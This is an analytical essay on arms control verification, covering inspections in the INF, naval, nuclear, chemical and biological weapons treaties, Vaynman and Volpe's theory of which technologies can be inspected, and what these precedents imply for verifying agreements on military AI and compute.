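It is harder still to show that better inspections would have prevented the Iraq War. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into a security school, which holds that Washington wanted to remove a threat from weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Two scholars who emphasise security argue on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the main American motive was to stop a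 suspected nuclear programme. If they are right, convincing inspections could have removed the reason for war, but they might have removed only the justification if the hegemony school is right.

Coe and Vaynman also need to show that some form of inspection could have satisfied Washington. Their best evidence is that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth. But the group worked under American occupation, and no surviving government could have granted that kind of access. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that both states know how dangerous openness is, yet they find that the United States was largely unaware of how pressing this danger was for Iraq. Part of the failure therefore came from a misunderstanding that the model doesn't include.

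The Carnegie Endowment judged that UN inspectors got the picture in Iraq largely right while the world's best intelligence services were getting it wrong. Critics such as the Washington Institute warned at the time that imperfect inspections would create a false sense of security, as they had before 1990, when the IAEA missed a multibillion-dollar nuclear weapons programme. But according to another post on Duck of Minerva, even flawed inspections can close off the cheapest places to build a weapon, which makes cheating more expensive. In the example with λ = 0.2, raising the cost of an attempt from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the detection rate a deal needs from 0.73 to 0.62.

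### The missile talks of the 1980s

Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over the same missiles. The first round, from 1980 to 1983, ended without an agreement, and the second, from 1985 to 1987, led to the INF Treaty.

The missiles were carried on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not track them. In the first round, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to spy. Later, when an agreement began to look possible, American officials grew alarmed that their own proposal might let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology, advanced radar and secret industrial processes. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the factory where Kellogg's made the cereal. The CIA recommended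 dropping on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, negotiators looked for the least access that would still let them verify compliance. Their hardest problem was a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and it still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, inspectors could distinguish the missiles by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

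The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk, watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but not to enter the plant. When a railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and X-ray it with a machine called CargoScan. The image showed little about the missile beyond the length of its second stage. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a canister and have it opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch outside a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), no earlier US treaty had allowed either country's inspectors into the other.

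Negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations under these rules. This fits the model, in which detection has to be good enough to deter cheating but doesn't have to be perfect.

Even a machine designed to reveal very little could cause alarm. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to the way CargoScan stored its images on magnetic tape, among other things. On 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile. It sat in a building under American watch until 9 March, when the Soviets moved it out unscanned. Two more followed, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists, though the inspectors got one of the canisters opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month CargoScan was running under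 revised procedures. Coe and Vaynman mention another Soviet complaint, that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

A sceptic could credit the treaty to Mikhail Gorbachev instead. The first round of talks ended in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, not over inspections. The American demand for unlimited access may not have been serious either. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it could not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and by January 1986 was proposing to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, according to the chronology *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

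The Soviet reassessment of inspections was also political, since it depended partly on what a new leadership regarded as dangerous. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. His civilian colleagues overruled him because they had concluded that the armed forces were mostly hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. The Soviet Union then offered to let inspectors inside its missile plants, which was more than the United States wanted.

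The American side supports Coe and Vaynman better. Washington had seen no comparable change of outlook, yet officials there retreated from unlimited inspections once they thought they might have to accept them. Less than a month before the signing, the limits were settled but verification was still in dispute, and the Americans were trying to keep some of their own sites off the list. The technical work also began before Gorbachev took office. In late 1983, just after the talks had collapsed, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses the INF case to argue that such technology can be a tool of statecraft as well as a way to catch cheating. Gorbachev probably made an agreement possible, and the narrow inspections made it acceptable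 to both militaries.

### How far do the cases reach?

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ in period, weapons and type of state. Besides Iraq and the Cold War, they study the years between the world wars. Governments then limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt British promises to defend it.

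The rivalries they cover account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also picked the cases themselves, and a random sample might have included more rivals who never discussed inspections. Of the many Cold War negotiations, they compare only two pairs in detail.

A government that doesn't want an agreement can always say that inspectors are spies, and the complaint will sound as sincere as a real one. Private records are better evidence of what officials believed because they weren't written to persuade the other side. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman cite, the CIA compared what each superpower would learn from inspecting the other. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research and the United States to gain more overall from collateral information,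 because Soviet society was so closed. Such documents show that the fear of spying was genuine and common, but not that it was usually the decisive obstacle.

### Three ways to soften the trade-off

One remedy is to let a third party inspect and report only whether the state is complying. In principle, this solves the problem because the rival never sees the military bases. But both sides have to trust the inspectors, and in Iraq each side had doubts. Iraq had good reason to think that American intelligence had infiltrated UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission. Critics on the other side attacked the commission that replaced it, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) collects press attacks on Blix, including one that called him a liar with anti-American views. The Washington Institute had noted that he was head of the IAEA when it missed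 Iraq's nuclear programme. An international body also depends on states for much of its intelligence and many of its experts, so it is hard to separate the inspectors from their governments.

Better sensors that work from outside the country, as satellites do, reduce the need for inspectors and make more deals possible without intrusive access. Those that work inside it can be more discreet than a person. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman asks whether a monitoring tool offers "demonstrable control" over what it collects. A host can fix a camera's resolution and line of sight. It can tell a human inspector where to go, but it can't stop her from turning her head or check what she remembers. The host also has to know how the device works, which is awkward if the monitoring state considers the technology secret, so old, familiar equipment may be the best choice.

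Remote verification has become more attractive because New START expired in February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) calls the treaty the final binding transparency framework for US and Russian strategic forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing visits to bases with "cooperative technical means".

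However, Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely if states use it for monitoring, mainly because the monitored state can't tell what a secret algorithm will infer from its data. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) raises the same worry about agreements on AI itself. Records of how a data centre has used its chips might also reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its compute, and a rival could store them and analyse them again with better systems later. A state that fears this will share less, and its rival will become more suspicious and ask for more. Better monitoring technology may therefore leave fewer terms that both would accept. Daley wants monitoring channels that let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on, but calls it conjecture whether this could work against a determined government.

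Finally, Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find arms control easier. Where newspapers report on the armed forces and private firms own the factories, an inspector has fewer secrets to find, and rivals can learn much without sending one. But few rivalries are between two open societies. When only one rival is open, the closed one can already read the other's budget debates, so it gains less from inspections and has more to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly in this position for most of the Cold War, which helps explain why Washington usually asked for inspectors and Moscow usually refused them.

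## Which technologies can be inspected without giving away other secrets?

An inspection reveals the least about other secrets when the technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, as a uranium plant is. Rivals may not need inspectors at all when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, as a battleship does from a cargo ship. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use these two observations to explain which weapons states can agree to limit. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

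### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship has heavy guns and armour, but a microbe in a vaccine laboratory may be identical to one in a weapons laboratory.
- **Development pathways.** Military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and production methods, or from different ones.
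- **Deployment patterns.** Armed forces may keep and operate the technology in ways that no civilian would.
- **Conversion speed.** The faster a state can turn civilian equipment into weapons, the less time others have to notice.

The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further. Inspecting a more integrated technology can give away more secrets. Suppose that Arland and Borland ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones, and Arland sends inspectors to a civilian drone factory in Borland. The inspectors may find weak points that Borland's other military drones share. They may also learn how many drones the factory could build in a war, which would make the factory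 a target, and they could copy the power system of a commercial model. Inspectors at a uranium plant would learn very little about Borland's army, though they would learn a good deal about uranium.

The two dimensions yield four predictions:

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Checking is easy and reveals little else. | Modest prospects. States rely on satellites and spies, or restrict what inspectors can see. |
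| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. | Worst prospects, or a "dead zone". Checking requires inspections that would reveal too much. |

These are predictions with other things equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also matter.

### What happened to 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from rifles to malicious software. They counted five of these twice because the technology changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they graded the technology, looked for attempted and completed agreements, and examined how the parties planned to monitor them.

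| Group | Episodes | With an agreement | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish, niche** | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 |
| **Easy to distinguish, widely used** | 16 | 16 | Mostly conventional weapons, such as warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish, niche** | 6 | 3 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early long-range rockets, early rifles or hypersonic vehicles |
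| **Hard to distinguish, widely used** | 5 | 1 | Biological weapons since 1953, without verification; none on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology since 1970 |

The researchers rate 23 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. In three of the neutral episodes, victors imposed the limits on a defeated country, so the technology may have made little difference.

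States reached an agreement in all 18 episodes with an easily distinguished technology, compared with 4 of the other 11. Among the easily distinguished technologies, integration affected the kind of monitoring but not whether states agreed. The naval treaties between the world wars had no inspections. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons, but only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

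### How missiles became easy to tell from space rockets

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. In the early 1960s, this made it harder to limit missiles. American spy satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but according to an intelligence estimate that year, the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States did much the same, launching its first satellite on a modified ballistic missile.

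In January 1964, President Johnson proposed freezing American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. Each country could keep building space rockets without limit, but it would have to declare the factories, announce its production plans and every launch, and let inspectors look at each rocket before it flew. It would also have to explain what each rocket was for, so that it could not stockpile them and later turn them into missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the talks failed.

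The similarity of the rockets was one of several obstacles. In the appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe add that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon, so a freeze would have come at a bad time for the Soviets. American officials privately worried that inspections might reveal how US warheads were designed to get past defences, and decided that opening certain factories was not in their country's interest.

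Over the next few years, missiles and space rockets became less alike. Missiles had to survive an attack and fire at short notice, so the superpowers moved them into hardened silos in remote places and later onto mobile launchers. Missiles also came to rely mostly on solid fuel, which doesn't have to be loaded just before launch. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier payloads, kept their liquid fuel, and spent days being prepared on open pads at well-known sites. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to a first agreement in 1972, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

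Coe and Vaynman had credited this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate drew on differences between the two kinds of rocket and between their launch sites, and owed little to better cameras. Both changes were probably necessary, because American analysts could have learned little from Soviet silos they could not photograph, and photographs had been of limited help while either kind of rocket might be on the pad. The superpowers also had stronger reasons to agree by then, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them and their nuclear forces were roughly equal.

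The distinction between space rockets and missiles may not last. According to Vaynman and Volpe, China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and Iran has tested a solid-fuel rocket for putting satellites into orbit. These features make space rockets look more like missiles, and neither government had to break an agreement to adopt them.

### How satellites became hard to tell from weapons

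Early satellites could do so little that their purpose was hard to hide. A spy satellite usually flew over the poles so that, as the Earth turned, each pass covered new territory. In 1969, an American intelligence analyst showed that orbits, radio signals and other public information were usually enough to identify what the Soviet Union had launched.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but has no provisions for verification. American officials had considered inspecting launches but decided that their own intelligence was good enough, and they worried that the Soviet Union would ask to inspect the launches of American spy satellites in return. They also saw little reason for either side to cheat, because a missile could deliver a warhead more cheaply and effectively than a satellite. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence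 for the theory than it seems, because a ban needs little checking when neither side much wants the weapon.

In the 1970s, spacecraft became more versatile. A craft that can approach and dock with a satellite can repair it or wreck it. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would practise attacks on satellites under cover of routine docking, while some Soviet analysts feared that the US Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Armed forces also came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors bought commercial satellite services.

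Vaynman and Volpe count three failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons after these changes. President Carter's administration began the first in 1978, although its officials knew that a ban would be very hard to verify because so many spacecraft could double as weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused because they considered it civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that it would never attack a satellite. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons.

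The second attempt, in 1981 and 1982, consisted largely of Soviet proposals that the Reagan administration rejected. In 1984, the administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might show what a particular spacecraft could do, but letting inspectors near American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk" to secret information. In the last round, from 1987 to 1989, the United States thought a ban would need on-site inspections but was still unwilling to accept what they might reveal, even though it agreed to elaborate missile inspections in the same years.

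The 1984 report is weak evidence of what prevented a deal because it was a public defence of a decision not to negotiate, and the United States successfully tested its own anti-satellite weapon the following year. The Carter records are more persuasive because they are internal papers from an administration that wanted a ban. The timing also supports the theory, because the anti-satellite talks had stalled well before the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the collapse in US-Soviet relations that some scholars blame for the failure. Relations were still good enough in June 1979 for the two governments to sign the second SALT agreement on missiles.

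### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Civilian and military nuclear programmes are very hard to tell apart from outside. A power station typically needs uranium in which 3 to 5 percent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, and a plant that makes this fuel can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb. Another kind of plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into a reactor or a weapon. In 1967, a senior US official wrote that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but could seldom establish what went on inside.

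The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with this by combining a narrow ban with close inspection. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them, but they could still enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they let the IAEA verify that the purpose was peaceful.

These checks, known as safeguards, depend heavily on measurement and accounting. In 1965, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described what inspectors would need at a plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges. They would have constant access to the perimeter of the process buildings and would measure the electricity and uranium going in, and the enriched uranium and leftover material coming out. If the operator were secretly making uranium for bombs, the quantities should no longer add up. Inspectors could do much of this without seeing the centrifuges up close, just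 as American inspectors later watched the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted such checks because nuclear plants have few uses and are separate from other military and industrial sites. Their best evidence comes from West Germany. In 1967, officials in Bonn worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal the German nuclear industry's secrets, but they didn't mention any danger to the country's other forces. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, since Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. To calm the fear of industrial espionage, President Johnson offered to open peaceful American nuclear plants to the same inspectors.

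When Iraq's hidden nuclear programme came to light in the early 1990s, the IAEA sought more access. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors stronger tools for finding secret work, but only at nuclear sites. It did not cover spot checks of ordinary military bases, where inspectors would have seen much more.

The treaty's terms were unequal, however, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons and the safeguards didn't require them to open their weapons plants. West Germany's consent is good evidence that a state will let a rival's nationals into its civilian nuclear industry, but much weaker evidence that two nuclear powers would let each other into their warhead plants.

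### How much depends on the grading?

Vaynman and Volpe give no formula for combining the attributes. They ask researchers to weigh them and choose "high" or "low". High cost helps to make nuclear technology niche, but satellites and air defences, which are also expensive, count as widely used because they have so many uses. That is reasonable, though another researcher might have judged differently. The dates also depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe divide the two rocket episodes at 1970, after the failed freeze and before the first SALT agreement, although the United States had begun moving missiles into silos in the mid-1960s.

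The grading matters most for chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe grade both chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons as hard to distinguish, niche in the armed forces, and widely used in the economy. Yet they put chemical weapons in the niche group, where the intrusive inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention fit the theory, and biological weapons in the dead zone, where the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification also fits. If both were in the dead zone, 2 of 5 niche episodes and 2 of 6 dead-zone episodes would have an agreement, so the two groups would barely differ. If both were in the niche group, the figures would be 4 of 7 and 0 of 4. That would suit the theory better, but the theory would then have to explain why only one of the two treaties has inspections.

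The groups are also small. Even with the original grading, distributing the four agreements on hard-to-distinguish technologies at random among the eleven episodes would put at least three of them in the niche group about a third of the time.

It is also unclear what should count as an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, an arrangement among suppliers to restrict exports, as an agreement on early drones. The regime still existed after 2006, but they record no agreement on recent drones because states added nothing new and the old limits covered few of the drones on sale. Several firearms agreements have no verification, which Vaynman and Volpe take as a sign that states preferred to rely on their own intelligence, but the parties may not have cared enough to check.

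The tally is therefore better evidence that distinguishability matters than that integration does. The evidence that integration matters comes mainly from the records of the anti-satellite and nuclear negotiations, in which officials discussed what inspectors would see.

### What the theory implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They think a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from outside, with any difference in its code, so an inspector would have to examine how it works. But AI is likely to spread through many weapons and commercial products, and a government that showed a rival one system might reveal weaknesses in others. They expect this obstacle to remain even if states come to understand AI better and are evenly matched.

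Vaynman and Volpe advise limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Some agreements on lasers already work this way. Several navies have promised not to use lasers in ways that endanger the crews of each other's ships. No one has to inspect the lasers, because a crew would know if it were attacked. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, as is usual with limits on use, a response comes only after the damage is done.

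AI is not among the 24 technologies, so the forecast is an extrapolation. It is most convincing for software inside weapons, which closely matches the description of the dead zone. It is less convincing for training the most powerful models, which requires large data centres that few organisations can afford.

An agreement on training would probably limit or monitor chips and data centres, which the study barely covers. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, general-purpose technologies and means of production because they are not weapons in themselves. In a separate table, they grade semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put both in the dead zone. They say that states have never seriously considered limiting such technologies, mainly because mutual restraint offered little benefit. Including them would therefore have overstated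 the evidence for the theory. Leaving them out was fair, but it means that the data contain no case in which rivals badly wanted to limit something like a chip and tried to work out how.

The appendix describes an attempt to police general-purpose machinery. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany, where many of the roughly 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Allied inspectors had instructions to separate ordinary machines from those intended for war material, but many machines could do both kinds of work. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, which Germany allowed only because it had lost the war.

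Nuclear safeguards offer a more hopeful precedent, because an enrichment plant is also a means of production and inspectors can check it largely by measuring what goes in and out. A large data centre is similarly expensive and uses a similarly large amount of electricity, but like the German factories it can do many kinds of work, and inspectors can't tell which kind it is doing from electricity readings alone.

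## Which past limits on weapons held, and which were broken?

In the past century, the great powers largely kept their promises to limit battleships for about fifteen years, then abandoned them. The Soviet Union promised to have no biological weapons but secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. Governments destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, though Syria hid others. Most countries that gave up landmines have kept their word, but five European countries recently left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

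| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington and London naval treaties** (1922 and 1930) | Size and total tonnage of large warships, later also of smaller ones | Spies, naval attachés and newspapers | Limits on totals held until the end of 1936, but several ships were overweight |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** (1972) | All development, production and possession | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
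| **Chemical Weapons Convention** (1993) | All development, production, possession and use | Declarations and international inspectors | Still in force, and declared stocks were gone by 2023 |
| **Mine Ban Treaty** (1997) | All production, possession and use of anti-personnel mines | Annual reports by each party on itself | Still in force, but five parties left in 2025 and 2026 |

### Battleships between the wars

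After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones if Britain and Japan also made large cuts. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the treaty of February 1922 required the United States to give up 771,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. It set the three fleets' capital ship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3, gave France and Italy smaller shares, and stopped most battleship construction for ten years.

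Japan had reasons to accept the smallest share of the three. Its chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The parties also promised not to build or enlarge naval bases and fortifications in the Pacific. Without such bases, the US Navy would struggle to fight near Japan, so a 5:3 ratio left Japan dominant in East Asian waters.

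The treaty had no inspections because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, battleships took years to build and nobody could hide the work. The British Admiralty knew that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected them to notice large ones.

Most of the cheating was therefore on weight. Citing naval historians, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* lists the Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia as 20 percent heavier than announced. The British discovered the Gorizia's true weight only when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Two converted American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit for conversions. Washington justified the difference with a clause that allowed extra armour against air and submarine attack. The list also includes the battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in November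 1937, after the treaties had expired, so it didn't violate them.

One of these historians, Robert Kaufman, concluded that Japan broke the rules systematically and that the United States missed most of the violations. Even so, no party secretly built an extra battleship.

A greater weakness was that the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which could displace up to 10,000 tons each, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The navies began to compete in heavy cruisers and submarines instead. Coe and Vaynman find that the great powers still spent less on large warships for over a decade, even as they kept building other arms, so Arms Control Wonk is too harsh when it cites this shift to call the ten-year pause in battleship building a fiction.

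The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. It allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70 percent in light ones, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits. Many Japanese naval officers resented their country's smaller share, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave.

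The naval treaty limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, and Britain laid down two new battleships the next day. The United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, and its 1936 plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Critics later blamed the treaties for leaving the country unprepared for the Second World War, but Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation at the 1930 naval talks, blamed Congress, the president and the public.

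### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol had already banned using germs in war, and the convention also banned states from making or keeping them. A party that suspected cheating could consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

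The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in November 1969. He did so partly because his advisers thought them unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer states might copy an American programme.

Soviet leaders reached the opposite conclusion. Within about two years of signing, they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that did secret weapons work. By some estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed as many as 60,000 people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir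 Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The convention had been in force for fourteen years when Pasechnik defected. If cheating stays hidden that long, a state in the earlier repeated arming game (T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1) needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.95 to comply. Faster detection might not have been enough to secure compliance. In the game, the victim responds to cheating by arming again, but the United States had given up germ weapons for its own reasons and had little desire to resume making them.

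From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over an inspection system. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and might expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Nearly 190 states now belong to the convention, which still has no inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) warns that states could likewise sign an agreement on military AI and report voluntarily, with nobody verifying compliance.

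### Chemical weapons under international inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Each party must declare its chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, because some ingredients of poison gas have civilian uses. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. The host can't refuse, though it may cover up sensitive equipment. No party had used this right by 2025.

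Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its roughly 40,000 tonnes in September 2017, and the United States finished destroying its almost 28,000 tonnes in July 2023. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012, mainly because destruction was expensive and difficult to do safely. Inspectors could monitor the remaining stocks, so the delays gave the two countries little opportunity to cheat.

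However, these figures cover only what governments declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors have little chance of finding the tiny amount needed for an assassination, but a better chance of finding an arsenal large enough for a war, with its factories, storage sites and filled shells.

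The destruction was also not entirely due to the convention. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its existing chemical weapons. The convention added a deadline and foreign inspectors, and it required Russia to destroy its weapons too.

### Landmines and the European withdrawals

The Mine Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997, gives each party four years to destroy its stocks of anti-personnel mines and ten years to clear its minefields. Governments report on their own progress, and campaigners publish an independent survey, the *Landmine Monitor*. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

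Some parties to the Mine Ban Treaty gave up weapons they had relied on. Finland's army had counted on mines to defend the country's border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, but Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to withdraw from the treaty. Each gave six months' notice in the summer of 2025. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five argued that they should not deny themselves a weapon that Russia used freely. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text doesn't provide for this.

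The five countries left openly, and some 160 others remain. But the countries most likely to fight a large land war were either already outside the treaty or among those that left. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar gap. Wan and colleagues credit it with making these weapons more damaging to a user's reputation, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war.

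### Would the parties have complied anyway?

In the early 1990s, several scholars concluded that states generally comply with treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Members of this "managerial school", most famously Abram and Antonia Chayes, blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and changed circumstances. They recommended consultation and technical help rather than punishment.

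Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may only mean that states promised what they would have done anyway. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to orchestra rehearsals have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, and finds equally few mistakes in both. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have chosen easier music, and states choose their treaties in a similar way. Social scientists call this a selection problem.

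Downs and his co-authors judge how demanding a treaty is by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which they call the "depth of cooperation". In one of their models, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to enforce a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

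The 1979 SALT II agreement was shallow by this measure. It allowed the superpowers' weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, close to what they had already planned. The 1991 START I treaty was deeper, cutting warheads by about 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty alone produced these cuts, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

The best answer to the selection argument is that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Political scientists have debated this using the promise that International Monetary Fund members can make not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found considerable evidence that unobserved conditions that led states to make the promise also explained much of their compliance. Simmons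 and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed her statistical method and pointed out that evidence of selection does not rule out an effect of the treaty itself.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two effects for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared similar cases in which one country had joined and another had not. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the estimated chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

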